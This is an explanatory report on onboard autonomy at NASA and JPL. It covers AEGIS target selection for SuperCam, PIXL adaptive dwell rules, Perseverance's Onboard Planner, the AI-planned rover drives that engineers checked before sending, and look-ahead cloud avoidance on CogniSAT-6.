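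It is unknown whether a blind shot or a target chosen by a scientist would have revealed the same things. The rover would probably have stopped at both places without AEGIS, and scientists might have chosen the same rocks a sol or two later, but the software gave them a measurement before they had to decide whether to stay.

Most AEGIS results affect the plan less dramatically. Francis and Estlin give the example of a stop with three kinds of rock within reach. If AEGIS measured one the previous afternoon, the team can use its limited time on the other two. The team also has to record what the laser hit. After AEGIS ran at the end of the sol 1605 drive, they had the rover photograph the target in colour the next morning so that they could match the chemistry to a visible rock.

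## Perseverance: target selection for SuperCam

AEGIS had been in routine use on Curiosity for almost six years when JPL began testing it on a third rover, Perseverance. Perseverance landed in Jezero crater in February 2021 to study the crater's rocks and collect samples that a later mission might bring to Earth.

On Perseverance, AEGIS aims SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam. SuperCam identifies elements with LIBS and can also measure the sunlight that rock reflects at visible and infrared wavelengths, a technique called VISIR. Minerals absorb particular infrared wavelengths, so these measurements help scientists work out which minerals contain the elements. Silicon, for example, occurs in many minerals, and LIBS alone may not show which one the laser hit.

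Francis and colleagues report that SuperCam usually measures a row or grid of points spanning a few centimetres on a rock 2 to 7 metres away. It typically fires the laser 300 times per target, photographs the rock before and after, and records the sound of the shots with a microphone. The measurement is the same whether people or AEGIS chose the rock, so scientists can use the two sets of results together.

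### From test pictures to adjustable settings

JPL could rely on some of its testing for Curiosity. It added tests in software and on a nearly complete copy of Perseverance on Earth, then started testing on Mars with the actions that could do the least harm. The first test on Mars was on sol 383, in March 2022. According to NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*, SuperCam at first only photographed the rocks that AEGIS had picked, without firing its laser. The team changed several parameters as the tests went on.

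AEGIS first aimed SuperCam's laser on 18 May 2022 (sol 442), when it targeted two rocks. JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022) shows the second rock, which was about 5 metres from the rover. The rock's name, AEGIS_0442B, combines the sol number with a letter for the order of selection. The laser hit it at ten points in a line.

Francis and colleagues count sol 442 as the last test and sol 449 as the operations team's first use of the software. That first version had standard commands and few options. An expanded version followed on sol 698, in February 2023. Matthew Brand, a SuperCam engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says the team nicknamed the two versions AEGIS-Lite and AEGIS-Heavy.

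| | AEGIS-Lite | AEGIS-Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| First use by the operations team | Sol 449, May 2022 | Sol 698, February 2023 |
| Settings for AEGIS and SuperCam | Standard | Adjustable |
| Measurements | LIBS | LIBS and VISIR |
| Targets per run | One or two | Up to five |
| Where it can look for targets | To the rover's right | To the right and in front |

JPL lists other features it added for Perseverance, including two that make the timing of target selection and measurement more flexible. AEGIS can search a picture the rover took earlier, so it does not always need a new one. It can also store a chosen target's location while the rover sleeps, so that SuperCam can measure the target later, when there is more time or energy.

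Postponing the stereo calculation also saves about two minutes per run, a large share of the total. Perseverance can correct its mast's aim to about 1 milliradian, half the usual error on Curiosity. AEGIS can also search pictures from the hazard cameras, which show the ground within reach of the rover's arm, and the results could help people decide whether to use the arm.

### What people set before a run

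Setting up AEGIS takes the operations team little extra work. For most runs, the team chooses where to point the camera for the source image and checks a few key parameters. The direction matters because AEGIS can only choose rocks that appear in that image.

The team also prepares SuperCam's instructions, using the same tools as for targets it chooses itself. It decides whether SuperCam will measure the target right away or later. If the measurement is later, the team must not schedule drives or arm movements in the meantime, because of the safety checks described below.

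The team can change the target profile with every uplink plan but usually does not. Francis and colleagues found that the default profile, which favours light-toned outcrop, worked on many kinds of terrain, and the team has used it for long periods.

Leaving the profile alone saves work, but then nobody reconsiders the criteria for each stop. To look for something else, such as dark loose rocks, the team has to change the profile before seeing whether the next stop has any. If there are none, the new profile might do worse than the old one. A default that does reasonably well almost everywhere is therefore a sensible choice for a place seen only from a distance.

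### Three rounds of safety checks

The main dangers in using SuperCam are that sunlight can damage it if it points too close to the sun and that its laser could damage the rover. The laser is strong enough to leave small pits in the titanium target that the team uses to calibrate it.

The software checks for these dangers at three points:

| When | What the software checks | What happens if the check fails |
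|---|---|---|
| While AEGIS is choosing | Would this target bring SuperCam's aim too near the sun, or put part of the rover in the laser's path? | AEGIS rejects the target and can choose another |
| Just before the measurement | Have the arm or the wheels moved since AEGIS chose? | AEGIS cancels the observation |
| At each command | Do the pointing, focus and laser commands obey the rover's own safety rules? | The rover's flight software refuses the command |

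For the first check, operators define zones in which SuperCam may point, and AEGIS calculates the sun's current position. A rock on level ground is always below the horizon, so the sun is presumably a problem mainly when it is low or the rover is on a slope. To check whether the laser would hit the rover, AEGIS uses the actual positions of the arm and the suspension. The suspension matters because the rover's body and wheels sit at different angles on uneven ground.

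AEGIS's calculations for a target are valid only while the rover and its arm stay still. Driving changes the direction to the rock, and the arm could move between SuperCam and the rock. AEGIS therefore checks for movement just before the measurement and rejects the target if anything has moved. Because a rejection at that stage means losing the observation, the operations team tries to prevent such movement when it writes the plan.

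The last check applies to every command, including those that people send. SuperCam has a focus position in which sunlight cannot harm it. The flight software blocks any command that would turn the instrument towards the sun while the focus is out of that position, or move the focus while the instrument points near the sun. It also blocks the laser from firing if the beam would pass through the rover or a safety margin around it.

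This last layer would protect the hardware even without AEGIS's own checks, but it can only block unsafe actions, not choose another target. Suppose that AEGIS finds three good rocks, and the best one is behind the arm. With its own check, AEGIS discards that rock and SuperCam measures the second-best. Without the check, AEGIS would choose the rock behind the arm, the flight software would block the laser, and SuperCam would lose some or all of the observation.

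According to JPL, no AEGIS action on Perseverance has yet triggered the flight software's protections. This is good evidence that AEGIS's checks are at least as strict as the rover's. It can't be used to tell how often they are too strict, because rejecting a safe rock would not trigger the protections.

### When AEGIS picks soil

AEGIS's default profile favours pale outcrop. Where there is little or none, AEGIS commonly picks a float rock (one lying loose on the surface), which is often still a useful target.

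The profile does worse where the float rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow. When several stones close together enclose a patch of bare soil, Rockster may outline the patch as if it were a rock. The ranking favours the patch if it is paler than the stones.

For example, suppose that four dark pebbles, each 2 centimetres wide, surround a patch of pale soil 8 centimetres wide. The size filter removes the pebbles because they are too small for SuperCam's row of points, but it keeps the patch. The patch may then be the only candidate left, and it will probably outrank any darker rocks elsewhere in the picture because it is brighter. SuperCam therefore measures soil even though each step worked as designed.

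Francis and colleagues report that this happens in a small minority of runs. It is more common in areas with few rocks, and apparently also where the soil looks rough, perhaps because rough soil gives Rockster more edges to join up. They do not give a percentage, so Perseverance's record is hard to compare with Curiosity's.

AEGIS picks soil only by mistake, but the measurement still has some value, since the SuperCam team sometimes deliberately targets soil to study the loose material on the surface.

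### Runs that select nothing

In a small number of runs, AEGIS has not chosen a target. The filters may have removed every candidate because it was too small, outside the laser's range, or at a distance AEGIS could not estimate well enough. When no candidate is left, SuperCam does not attempt the observation.

In one unusual run, AEGIS selected no targets because the sun was in the source image. Perseverance had driven with Autonav, its self-navigation software, and stopped on a slope with the camera pointing west and tilted upwards enough to include the sun. In such poor light, AEGIS found very few targets, and it rejected all of them because their measured distances were unreliable.

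The operations team's camera direction and Autonav's safe route were both reasonable choices. But the team could not know exactly how the rover would be oriented when it stopped, and Autonav's route planning did not account for where the sun would be in a picture taken afterwards. For the rest of that series of drives, the team chose directions that would usually keep the camera from pointing west, even when the rover picked its own path.

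The fix changed the instructions but not the selection software. People had to examine the failed run and recognise that the sun had caused the failure. AEGIS could report that it had no target, but it could not turn the camera and try again.

### From Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel

The best figures for how much AEGIS contributes come from a drive in the spring of 2024. Between sols 1092 and 1175, Perseverance travelled 2.44 km from a place named Bunsen Peak to another named Bright Angel. Francis and colleagues count 48 uplink plans in those 83 sols:

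| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plans that included AEGIS | 45 of 48 |
| Plans in which AEGIS chose at least half of the targets | 35 |
| Plans in which AEGIS chose all of the targets | 12 |
| Targets that people chose | 56 |
| Targets that AEGIS chose | 56 |

People and AEGIS each chose half of the rocks that SuperCam measured with its usual row or grid of points. AEGIS's share was that large mainly because the rover spent so much time driving, which left less time for targets that people had chosen.

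AEGIS doubled the number of targets, assuming the team would have done nothing else with that time. In the 12 plans where it chose every target, SuperCam would have measured no rocks in this way without AEGIS, unless the team had tried blind targeting.

The terrain probably made this drive a favourable case for AEGIS. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that from sol 1096 the ground was too complex for Autonav, whose cautious settings often left it unable to find a path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see in the rover's pictures. These drives averaged about 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for Autonav drives. The rover therefore stopped far more often per kilometre than usual, which gave AEGIS more chances to select targets. Its 56 targets average one for every 44 metres, or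 roughly one per drive.

By 25 September 2024, AEGIS had chosen 170 targets for SuperCam, a third of them during this journey. It chose one target every sol and a half on the journey, compared with about one every five sols over the whole period since it first fired the laser.

The use of AEGIS has continued at much the same overall pace. JPL's total had reached 293 by 11 May 2026, again about one every five sols. The team includes AEGIS in most plans that have a drive, but leaves it out when energy is very short or when something else needs the time after the drive.

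The even split between people and software on this drive shows how much AEGIS was used, but not how well it chose, because the two worked under different conditions. People had hours and could study all the pictures that had reached Earth from a stop, while AEGIS had a few minutes and one source image. Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to give people only the pictures and time that the software had.

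### The pale rock of sol 910

AEGIS picked its best-known Perseverance target in September 2023, just after the rover had driven off the top of Jezero's ancient river delta into the Margin Unit, a band of rock whose origin is still uncertain. The target was a shiny, pale rock about 5 centimetres across, half buried and partly covered in sand and dust.

SuperCam measured ten points on the rock. Beck, Dehouck and colleagues report in *SuperCam detections of hydrated-silica in the Jezero crater* that nine of them were rich in silica, the compound of silicon and oxygen that makes up quartz and opal. The tenth was on dust or a dark coating. At the nine points, silica averaged 75% of the weight, but all the oxides SuperCam could measure added up to only 83.5%. Silica therefore made up about 90% of the measured total, and the team thought the rock was purer still. SuperCam had studied more than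 500 targets by then, and no other was like it.

The infrared readings showed that the silica contained some water. They resembled those of chalcedony, a form of silica made of very fine quartz fibres. An upgrade seven months earlier had allowed AEGIS to include infrared measurements. With the first version, the team would have learned that the rock was full of silica but would have had much less evidence of which kind.

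The mission team is interested in silica because it preserves traces of life well. On Earth, some of the oldest known microfossils come from silica-rich rocks. Beck and colleagues wrote that Perseverance would look for similar targets, so the measurement changed the team's search even though no one had requested it.

*From hydrated silica to quartz* (Beck, Beyssac and colleagues, 2025) describes six such rocks, at three places in and around the crater. People chose four of them, including the one in which SuperCam identified quartz. This was the first unambiguous detection of quartz as the main mineral in a rock on Mars. AEGIS chose the other two, the sol 910 rock and a later one on the crater's rim that is probably also quartz.

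AEGIS was not selecting for silica in either case. The default profile would favour a rock like the one on sol 910 just because it was pale. Pale rocks are more likely than dark ones to be rich in silica, so the profile helped, but it would also have led AEGIS to many ordinary pale rocks.

A conference summary of the same work, also titled *From Hydrated Silica to Quartz*, gives SuperCam's total as more than 950 targets. AEGIS had chosen roughly a fifth of them. If every target were equally likely to be one of the six silica finds, AEGIS would have about a one-in-three chance of getting two or more. Its two finds therefore don't suggest that it is better than people at finding silica.

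Shadows also reduced the infrared data from both rocks that AEGIS found. On sol 910, only four of the ten points gave good infrared readings, and on the later rock none did. SuperCam's infrared instrument depends on reflected sunlight, and AEGIS often works late in the rover's day, when shadows are longer. Two rocks are too few to show that shadows affect its targets more than others. But a person who saw a shadow across a rock could choose a sunnier one or wait until morning.

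JPL describes the sol 910 rock as the first silica-rich material detected at Jezero from an ancient hydrothermal system, in which hot water moved through the ground. Beck and colleagues prefer this explanation but state it more cautiously. In their model, quartz formed at some depth, opal at the surface, and the sol 910 chalcedony in between. Heat from the impact that made the crater might have driven the water. They call their model the simplest but add that the three kinds of silica could have formed at different times or in different settings.

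All the stones that consist mostly of silica were also float (loose rock), so they may have come from somewhere else. The team first proposed, in 2024, that water had dissolved olivine, a mineral common in the crater, and left behind both silica and carbonates. The scientists changed their explanation as the rover found more rocks, which they could do only because they were comparing the AEGIS target with the rest of the mission's data.

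The identification of the sol 910 rock as chalcedony rests on the infrared readings. SuperCam could have settled the question with Raman spectroscopy, which identifies minerals from the way they scatter laser light. The team confirmed the quartz this way, but the usual AEGIS observation does not include Raman spectroscopy, and Beck and colleagues had no Raman data for the sol 910 rock.

### Deciding whether to stay

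An early measurement can be useful whether it reveals an interesting rock, as with the silica find, or an ordinary one. Roger Wiens, who leads the SuperCam team, explained in NASA's account of the first laser test that quick results can alert people to unusual rocks before the rover moves on. If the results are ordinary, the team may decide it has no reason to stay.

JPL gives one case of this second kind, citing a 2023 paper by Verma. SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the rocks at a site lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove on without sampling there. Sampling is among the slowest things Perseverance does, because the team has to choose a rock, study it closely and drill a core. Skipping an unnecessary sample saves far more time than the few minutes AEGIS takes.

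This influences the mission more than an extra measurement does by itself. People decided to leave, but AEGIS's choice of rock determined part of the evidence they used, and the weaknesses of the default profile could matter more here. If AEGIS picks soil or an unrepresentative stone, the team might conclude that a site lacks something that is present in the outcrop a few metres away.

The team can partly guard against that mistake. SuperCam's pictures show what the laser hit, and the team can use navigation and orbital images to judge whether the target is typical of the site. JPL does not specify the site, the chemistry or the number of targets the team relied on, so it is hard to judge how much the AEGIS data contributed to the decision.

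A decision to leave is also harder to check than a decision to stay. If the team stays because of a promising result, the next measurements will soon confirm or refute it. Once the rover has driven on, the team rarely has a reason to send it back to find out what they missed.

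## Perseverance: choosing how long to measure and when to act

On Perseverance, AEGIS chooses which rock SuperCam measures. A second program sets how long an X-ray instrument measures each point on a rock that people have already chosen, and a third sets when the rover carries out the activities that people have planned.

### Why PIXL cannot measure every point for longer

PIXL, the Planetary Instrument for X-ray Lithochemistry, sits at the end of the rover's arm. It aims a narrow X-ray beam at the rock, and the elements there give off X-rays at energies that identify them. The beam covers a spot about 0.12 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a grain in a sandstone. A common scan has 2,337 points in a 5 by 7 millimetre area and takes about ten hours, so PIXL usually works overnight.

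PIXL normally spends 10 seconds measuring each point. A longer measurement, or dwell, collects more X-rays and gives a more precise result, but an extra 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours to the scan. People can't mark the interesting points beforehand, because they don't know where the rare grains are and the arm can't place PIXL precisely enough.

*Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's solution. After each 10-second dwell, software on the rover compares the result with rules that scientists have sent from Earth. If any rule matches, PIXL measures the same point for another 30 seconds. This quadruples the measuring time and so doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the square root of the time.

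People also limit the long dwells in each scan, typically to 45, or 22.5 minutes. When PIXL has used them all, it finishes the scan with 10-second dwells only.

### How a rule recognises a composition

PIXL's two detectors sort X-rays into 4,096 energy channels. The onboard software adds the two sets of readings and reduces them to 22 numbers, most of which measure how strong the signal is around the energy of a particular element. The modelling software needed to calculate how much of each compound the rock contains runs only on Earth, so the rules have to work with the 22 numbers.

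The team based its earliest rules on ternary diagrams, triangles that show the proportions of three components, with each corner standing for 100% of one component. The scientists put the compound they wanted at the top corner, the materials they most needed to distinguish from it at the second, and less important materials at the third. They then drew a line across the triangle and asked for long dwells at points that plotted above it.

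Suppose that a, b and c are the amounts of the three components, and the scientists want points where a is more than 40% of the total. The condition a/(a + b + c) > 0.4 rearranges to:

0.6a − 0.4b − 0.4c > 0

A point with amounts of 50, 30 and 20 scores 30 − 12 − 8 = 10, so it qualifies. Swapping the first two amounts lowers the score to −10, and the point no longer qualifies. The team then replaced a, b and c with estimates, each a weighted sum of the 22 numbers, so the rule became a single weighted sum that the rover could calculate quickly.

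This method works even if PIXL has never measured the compound. Once the team had measured tens of thousands of points on Mars, it switched to learning the weights from examples. For each compound, it set a threshold, such as 2.25% chromium oxide by weight, and labelled every past point +1 if above the threshold and −1 if below. A program then found the weights that best separated the two groups. The team repeated this with 27 thresholds for chromium oxide and picked 2.25% because that rule gave many correct detections and few false ones.

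The chromium rule gives the chromium signal a weight of 0.868, aluminium −0.208 and iron −0.127. If we ignore the other 19 numbers, a hypothetical point with signals of 5 for chromium, 10 for aluminium and 8 for iron scores about 1.2, which is above zero and triggers a long dwell. If only the chromium signal changes, to 2, the score falls to about −1.4 and PIXL moves on.

The rules for copper and zirconium are simpler. They trigger when the signal for that element changes by much more than its normal variation.

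### How well the rules worked on Mars

Lawson and colleagues took rules based on scans up to sol 751 and tested them on twelve later scans, from sols 847 to 921. The results show how the rules did on rock they had not been fitted to. Computers on Earth later calculated the composition of each point, so the team could count the points each rule had missed.

| Rule | Points found | Points missed | Share found | Long dwells on points below the threshold |
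|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 126 | 2 | 98% | 19 |
| Phosphorus oxide | 54 | 4 | 93% | 22 |
| Titanium oxide | 25 | 4 | 86% | 31 |
| Manganese oxide | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Carbonates | 68 | 488 | 12% | 85 |

The chromium and titanium rules target spinels, a group of oxide minerals, and the phosphorus rule targets phosphates. These minerals usually make up only a small part of a rock, and the rules detected most of the grains.

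The carbonate rule did badly because PIXL can't detect carbon. Scientists on Earth infer carbonate partly by comparing readings from PIXL's two detectors, but the onboard software adds the readings together first and loses that information.

Lawson and colleagues give a false-positive rate below 0.7% for every rule, which is the share of points below the threshold that triggered a long dwell. The formula printed in the paper instead describes the share of long dwells that went to such points. That share matters more for the budget and is much higher: 13% for chromium, 29% for phosphorus and about 55% for both titanium and carbonates. The copper rule wasted most of its roughly twenty long dwells on diffraction, in which crystals reflect X-rays from the beam and produce a signal that resembles an element's. Only four were on real copper enrichments.

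The high success rates are also based on only about 13,300 of the roughly 28,300 points in the scans. PIXL used up its budget of long dwells in ten of the twelve scans, and the team counted only points where the software could still act. A chromium-rich grain that PIXL reached after its last long dwell therefore does not count as missed.

### One scan, point by point

On sol 865, PIXL scanned a ground-down patch of a rock the team called Dragon's Egg Rock. The scan had 2,581 points and the usual limit of 45 long dwells. Of the points that received a long dwell, 28 matched the phosphorus rule, 16 matched the chromium rule and 9 matched the titanium rule. That makes 53 matches among at most 45 points, so some points must have matched more than one rule.

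The team later identified 60 phosphate points in the scan. At 10 seconds each, PIXL would have spent 600 seconds on them. Long dwells raised the total to 1,260 seconds, which means 22 of the points got one. When the team included the longer data, its estimate of phosphorus oxide in these minerals fell from 10.4% to 7.9%, though the long dwells also gave the selected points more weight in the average. A small amount of zirconium seen in the shorter data turned out not to be there.

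PIXL used its last long dwell at point 1254, about halfway through the scan. According to the team's simulation, the zirconium rule would have triggered at points 1277, 1526 and 2044, where zirconium oxide made up 0.7% to 1.1% of the weight. PIXL measured each of these points for 10 seconds. The first came only 23 points after the last long dwell, or about six minutes at the usual pace.

Long dwells at the three points would have taken 90 seconds. But the software assigns long dwells in the order PIXL reaches the points, and it can't save part of the budget for something rarer later. The team could have set a larger budget, as it had on some earlier scans, which allowed 100 or 150 long dwells. A separate allowance for zirconium would also have covered these points. The paper suggests cutting back the carbonate rule in rocks full of carbonate, where long dwells changed none of the results.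 That would not have helped on sol 865, because the rule never triggered.

A mistake by PIXL's software loses less data than a mistake by AEGIS. SuperCam doesn't measure a rock that AEGIS passes over, but PIXL measures every point in a scan for at least 10 seconds. People can use these short measurements to find points the software missed, as they did with the zirconium.

### What the extra time bought

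Long dwells increased the total measuring time on spinels by 39% to 263%, depending on the scan, and on phosphates by 44% to 300%. The increase for carbonates was only 2% to 25%, because they were so common that a few long dwells made little difference.

Lawson and colleagues found that measurements of the main elements were usually the same, within the margin of error, with or without the long dwells. The clearest benefit of the extra time was removing false detections of trace elements such as zinc and yttrium. The team had also hoped to find real trace elements such as cerium in the phosphates, but it found none. If PIXL had spent the same 22.5 minutes on ordinary dwells, it could have covered about 6% more points.

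*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that run physical experiments, counts PIXL as having demonstrated adaptive measurement on another planet, but not the scientific claims that the measurements support. Scientists still have to work out from the composition how the rock formed.

### Letting the rover keep its own timetable

The other program, the Onboard Planner, addresses the spare time and energy that Gaines and colleagues had found on Curiosity. Previously, people scheduled each activity for a fixed time. They did not know exactly how long an activity would take or how warm the rover would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. If an activity finished early, the rover often sat idle until the next one.

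Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes how the planner replaced this on 5 October 2023. People still send up the activities, together with limits on when each may run. The planner sets the actual times from the rover's current condition:

- the charge in the battery
- the temperature of the motors and instruments, and whether they have been heated yet
- how long activities have actually taken
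- how much data the rover is storing

Warming the motors takes longer and uses more energy in the morning cold. Two activities that need the same part of the rover warm can share the heating if they run close together in time.

The planner also decides when the rover naps, because Perseverance uses energy faster than it produces it whenever its main computer is awake.

Better timing can improve a measurement as well as save energy. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the arm, works best within a certain temperature range. Under fixed schedules, cautious heating often pushed it past that range. The planner can start heating later if the instrument is already warm, or start the measurement sooner if heating finishes early.

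### What triggers a new schedule

The planner makes a schedule when a new plan takes effect and when the rover wakes up. It makes another if an activity fails, if the rover's checks prevent one from starting, or if one ends much earlier or later than expected. While the rover is awake, a timer also triggers a new schedule about once an hour. By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles in 656 sols, about 16 per sol.

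Each time, the planner places activities in the schedule one by one, in a set order. It does not move an activity it has already placed to make room for another, which programmers call "backtracking". CASPER, the planner on Earth Observing-1, could move or delete activities to repair a conflict, but Perseverance's planner leaves this out to save computing time.

Suppose a panorama can run any time between 10:00 and 14:00, while a picture of a shadow has to start at 10:00. If the planner places the panorama first and puts it at 10:00, there is no room for the shadow picture. A program that backtracked could move the panorama to 11:00 and fit in both. Perseverance's planner would leave the shadow picture out, so the people preparing the plan would need to put that picture first in the order or forbid the panorama from starting before 11:00.

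This can save a lot of computing time. The rover carries out about 18 activities per sol, which can be ordered in more than six quadrillion ways. A backtracking program would not normally try them all, but it is hard to predict how many it would try. JPL could prove that the planner it flew always finishes. Chien's formula for its running time includes the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities should make it take at most about eight times as long, if nothing else changes.

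Flexible timing creates new work for the people who write the plans. If pictures before a drive take too long, the drive may miss its latest safe start time. The team can prevent this by setting a cutoff time for the pictures, whereas it used to leave a large gap between the two activities.

### Optional activities

Some of the energy the planner saves is lost if the rover doesn't use it soon, because the battery has limited capacity. The team therefore marks some activities as optional, and the planner runs them only if there are enough resources. The table shows, with invented numbers, how this might work for an optional panorama that uses 7% of the battery, in a plan that requires at least 40% charge at the end of the sol.

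| What has happened | Predicted charge without the panorama | Predicted charge with it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has just started | 45% | 38% | Leaves the panorama out |
| Arm work ended early and the motors were warmer than expected | 49% | 42% | Adds the panorama |
| Another activity then ran too long | 46% | 39% | Drops the panorama, if it has not begun |

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols starting at sol 1319, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the regular activities. The high success rate suggests that the rover nearly always had energy to spare, so the team could perhaps have added more optional activities. Some might also have fitted into a fixed schedule anyway.

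Chien places more value on ending a sol with more charge in the battery, which makes the team less likely to need a sol just for recharging and lets long work, such as taking a sample, finish sooner. The count of optional activities does not include this benefit.

Chien, Francis and Gaines, who all worked on the planner, say in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

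The baseline determines how much of such a gain can be credited to the planner. Comparing against the rover's first two and a half years would also pick up changes in the terrain and the team's experience, so simulated fixed schedules for the same sols would better isolate the planner's effect. The 7.7% covers only the optional activities, so it can't confirm the larger figure.

### Activities that people asked for

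*Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), a later talk by the same JPL researcher, Chien, puts the planner's total at more than 12,000 activities by December 2025, all "requested by scientists and engineers". The planner can move these activities and leave out optional ones, but it does not create new observations. Even when it adds a panorama to the schedule, it uses instructions that people have already written.

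In July 2024, on sol 1215, Perseverance drilled a sample containing possible signs of ancient microbial life from the rock Cheyava Falls. The planner was running a three-sol plan and controlled the timing, but the science team had chosen the rock and decided to drill it.

The team had tested the planner on Earth for about two years, partly by converting old plans into the new format, and tried it briefly on Mars three times before the switch. Chien reports very few problems since then. The team has gone back to fixed schedules only for solar conjunction, when the sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

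### A route drawn up on Earth

In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives that NASA called the first on another world to be planned by artificial intelligence. The planning software ran on Earth. JPL used Claude, Anthropic's family of generative AI models, to choose waypoints, the fixed positions that a rover drives between. The models used orbital images and slope maps, as human planners do.

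Buntz (2026) reports in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that the models wrote the route in the same command language that human drivers use. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They made one minor adjustment, according to Geo News' *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars*. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

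People could therefore reject or change the route before the rover moved, which they can't do when PIXL adds a long dwell or the Onboard Planner moves an activity. On Mars, Autonav normally steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The models chose a path but did not choose which rocks the rover would study.

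The main benefit would be shorter planning on Earth. Buntz reports that engineers estimate the method could halve route-planning time. Ten months after the drives, Verma (2026) wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring generative AI as a way to propose routes for Autonav.

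## Satellites that look ahead and choose where to point

When Earth Observing-1's software detected an eruption, the satellite usually had to wait hours or days before it could photograph the volcano again. JPL has since developed dynamic targeting, which fits the detection and the follow-up into one pass. The satellite images the ground ahead of it, and software on board classifies the scene. Before the satellite flies over that ground, it turns its main instrument towards or away from what the software found.

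The simplest use of looking ahead is to avoid clouds, which block the view of optical instruments as much as two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). EO-1 could only delete a cloudy image after taking it. A satellite that detects the cloud beforehand can photograph clear ground beside it, or save the storage for an image of another place.

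JPL tested the method in 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite about the size of a briefcase. Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite, and Ubotica supplied its payload, which includes an AI processor.

### How long the satellite has

CogniSAT-6 orbits at an altitude of 500 km. If it looks forward at 45 degrees from straight down, it sees ground about 500 km ahead, which it would reach in about 67 seconds at 7.5 km per second.

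That sum treats the Earth as flat. Because the surface curves away, the camera's line of sight actually meets the ground 522 km ahead. The point directly below the satellite also moves more slowly than the satellite itself, at about 7.06 km per second. The corrected time is 522 ÷ 7.06, or 74 seconds. The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Angle from straight down | Distance ahead | Time until the satellite is overhead |
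|---|---|---|
| 40° | 432 km | 61 seconds |
| 45° | 522 km | 74 seconds |
| 50° | 635 km | 90 seconds |

These times agree with the 60, 74 and 90 seconds in the flight report *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025).

Turning takes up most of this time. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so the whole satellite tilts forward for the first picture and then back for the second. To save time, it starts tilting back while the processor is still analysing the first picture. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) allows six seconds for the analysis. Moving a picture from the camera to the processor normally takes minutes, so the team had to send less data to cut this to seconds.

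Before the flights, Chien and colleagues aimed to complete the analysis and the turn in a total of 40 seconds. In a test over the Democratic Republic of Congo on 1 August 2025, the turn alone took 60 to 70 seconds. With a 50-degree look-ahead, that left 20 to 30 seconds to take the first picture and let the satellite settle before the second.

A steeper look-ahead angle would reduce the distortion in the first picture and give the clouds less time to move. The team thinks 45 degrees is feasible. A separate forward-looking camera would remove the need for the long turn.

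### From a picture of clouds to a pointing angle

The software on CogniSAT-6 chooses how far the satellite should roll to the left or right for its second picture:

1. A neural network labels each pixel of the first picture as cloud or clear.
2. The software averages the labels along the direction of flight, which gives one cloudiness value for each position from left to right.
3. It slides a window of fixed width across these values and adds up the cloudiness inside it.
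4. It picks the window with the lowest total and looks up the matching roll angle in a table that ground computers calculated beforehand.

Suppose six positions from left to right have cloudiness values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the window is three positions wide. The four possible windows have totals of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The software picks the third window, and the satellite rolls slightly to the right.

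The table also has to correct for the Earth's rotation. At the equator the ground moves east at about 465 metres per second, or 42 km in 90 seconds. Without this correction, a satellite flying south would photograph a different strip from the one it had chosen.

Looking so far forward caused another problem. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and at 50 degrees the bands no longer lined up. This interfered with the first cloud classifiers, so the team switched to one that uses a single broad band.

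### What the test flights showed

The first flight test took place in mid-July 2025. JPL reports that the satellite looked ahead, analysed the picture and decided where to point in less than 90 seconds, without human involvement. The team had run eight flight tests by 29 August and continued testing into September.

The flights showed that a small satellite could finish the whole sequence in time, even with one camera doing both jobs. JPL calls cloud avoidance "now proven", but neither its account nor the flight report gives a measure of how much clearer the chosen strips were than the ground directly below. The look-ahead pictures alone usually wouldn't settle this, because the comparison would leave out any cloud the classifier had missed. Someone would have to check the pictures by eye or against another satellite's data.

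The two accounts also differ on what the satellite does when the scene ahead is cloudy. JPL says it cancels the second picture. In the flight report's procedure, the satellite always picks the least cloudy window, with no stated cloud limit above which it would take no picture.

Japan's GOSAT-2, which monitors greenhouse gases, already uses a forward-looking camera to steer its main instrument away from clouds. This raised the number of clear-sky observations by a factor of 1.8, according to *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026). JPL's claim that CogniSAT-6 was the first satellite to look ahead and choose where to point therefore depends on its use of onboard AI for the analysis.

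JPL named storms as the next target for CogniSAT-6, followed by heat from wildfires and volcanoes. It also wants to pass detections between satellites, so that a trailing satellite could point at what a leading one found. The satellite company Loft Orbital announced that flight demonstrations for that project would start in June 2026, with more on other satellites in 2027 and 2028.

*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes tests in which a different spacecraft tracked the Moon continuously, using onboard software to find it in a stream of images and keep turning towards it. In early attempts the spacecraft swung past the Moon from side to side, but it was much steadier in two tests in late January 2026. The Moon is an easier target than a storm because its position is predictable, but the tests showed that image analysis could steer a spacecraft in real time.

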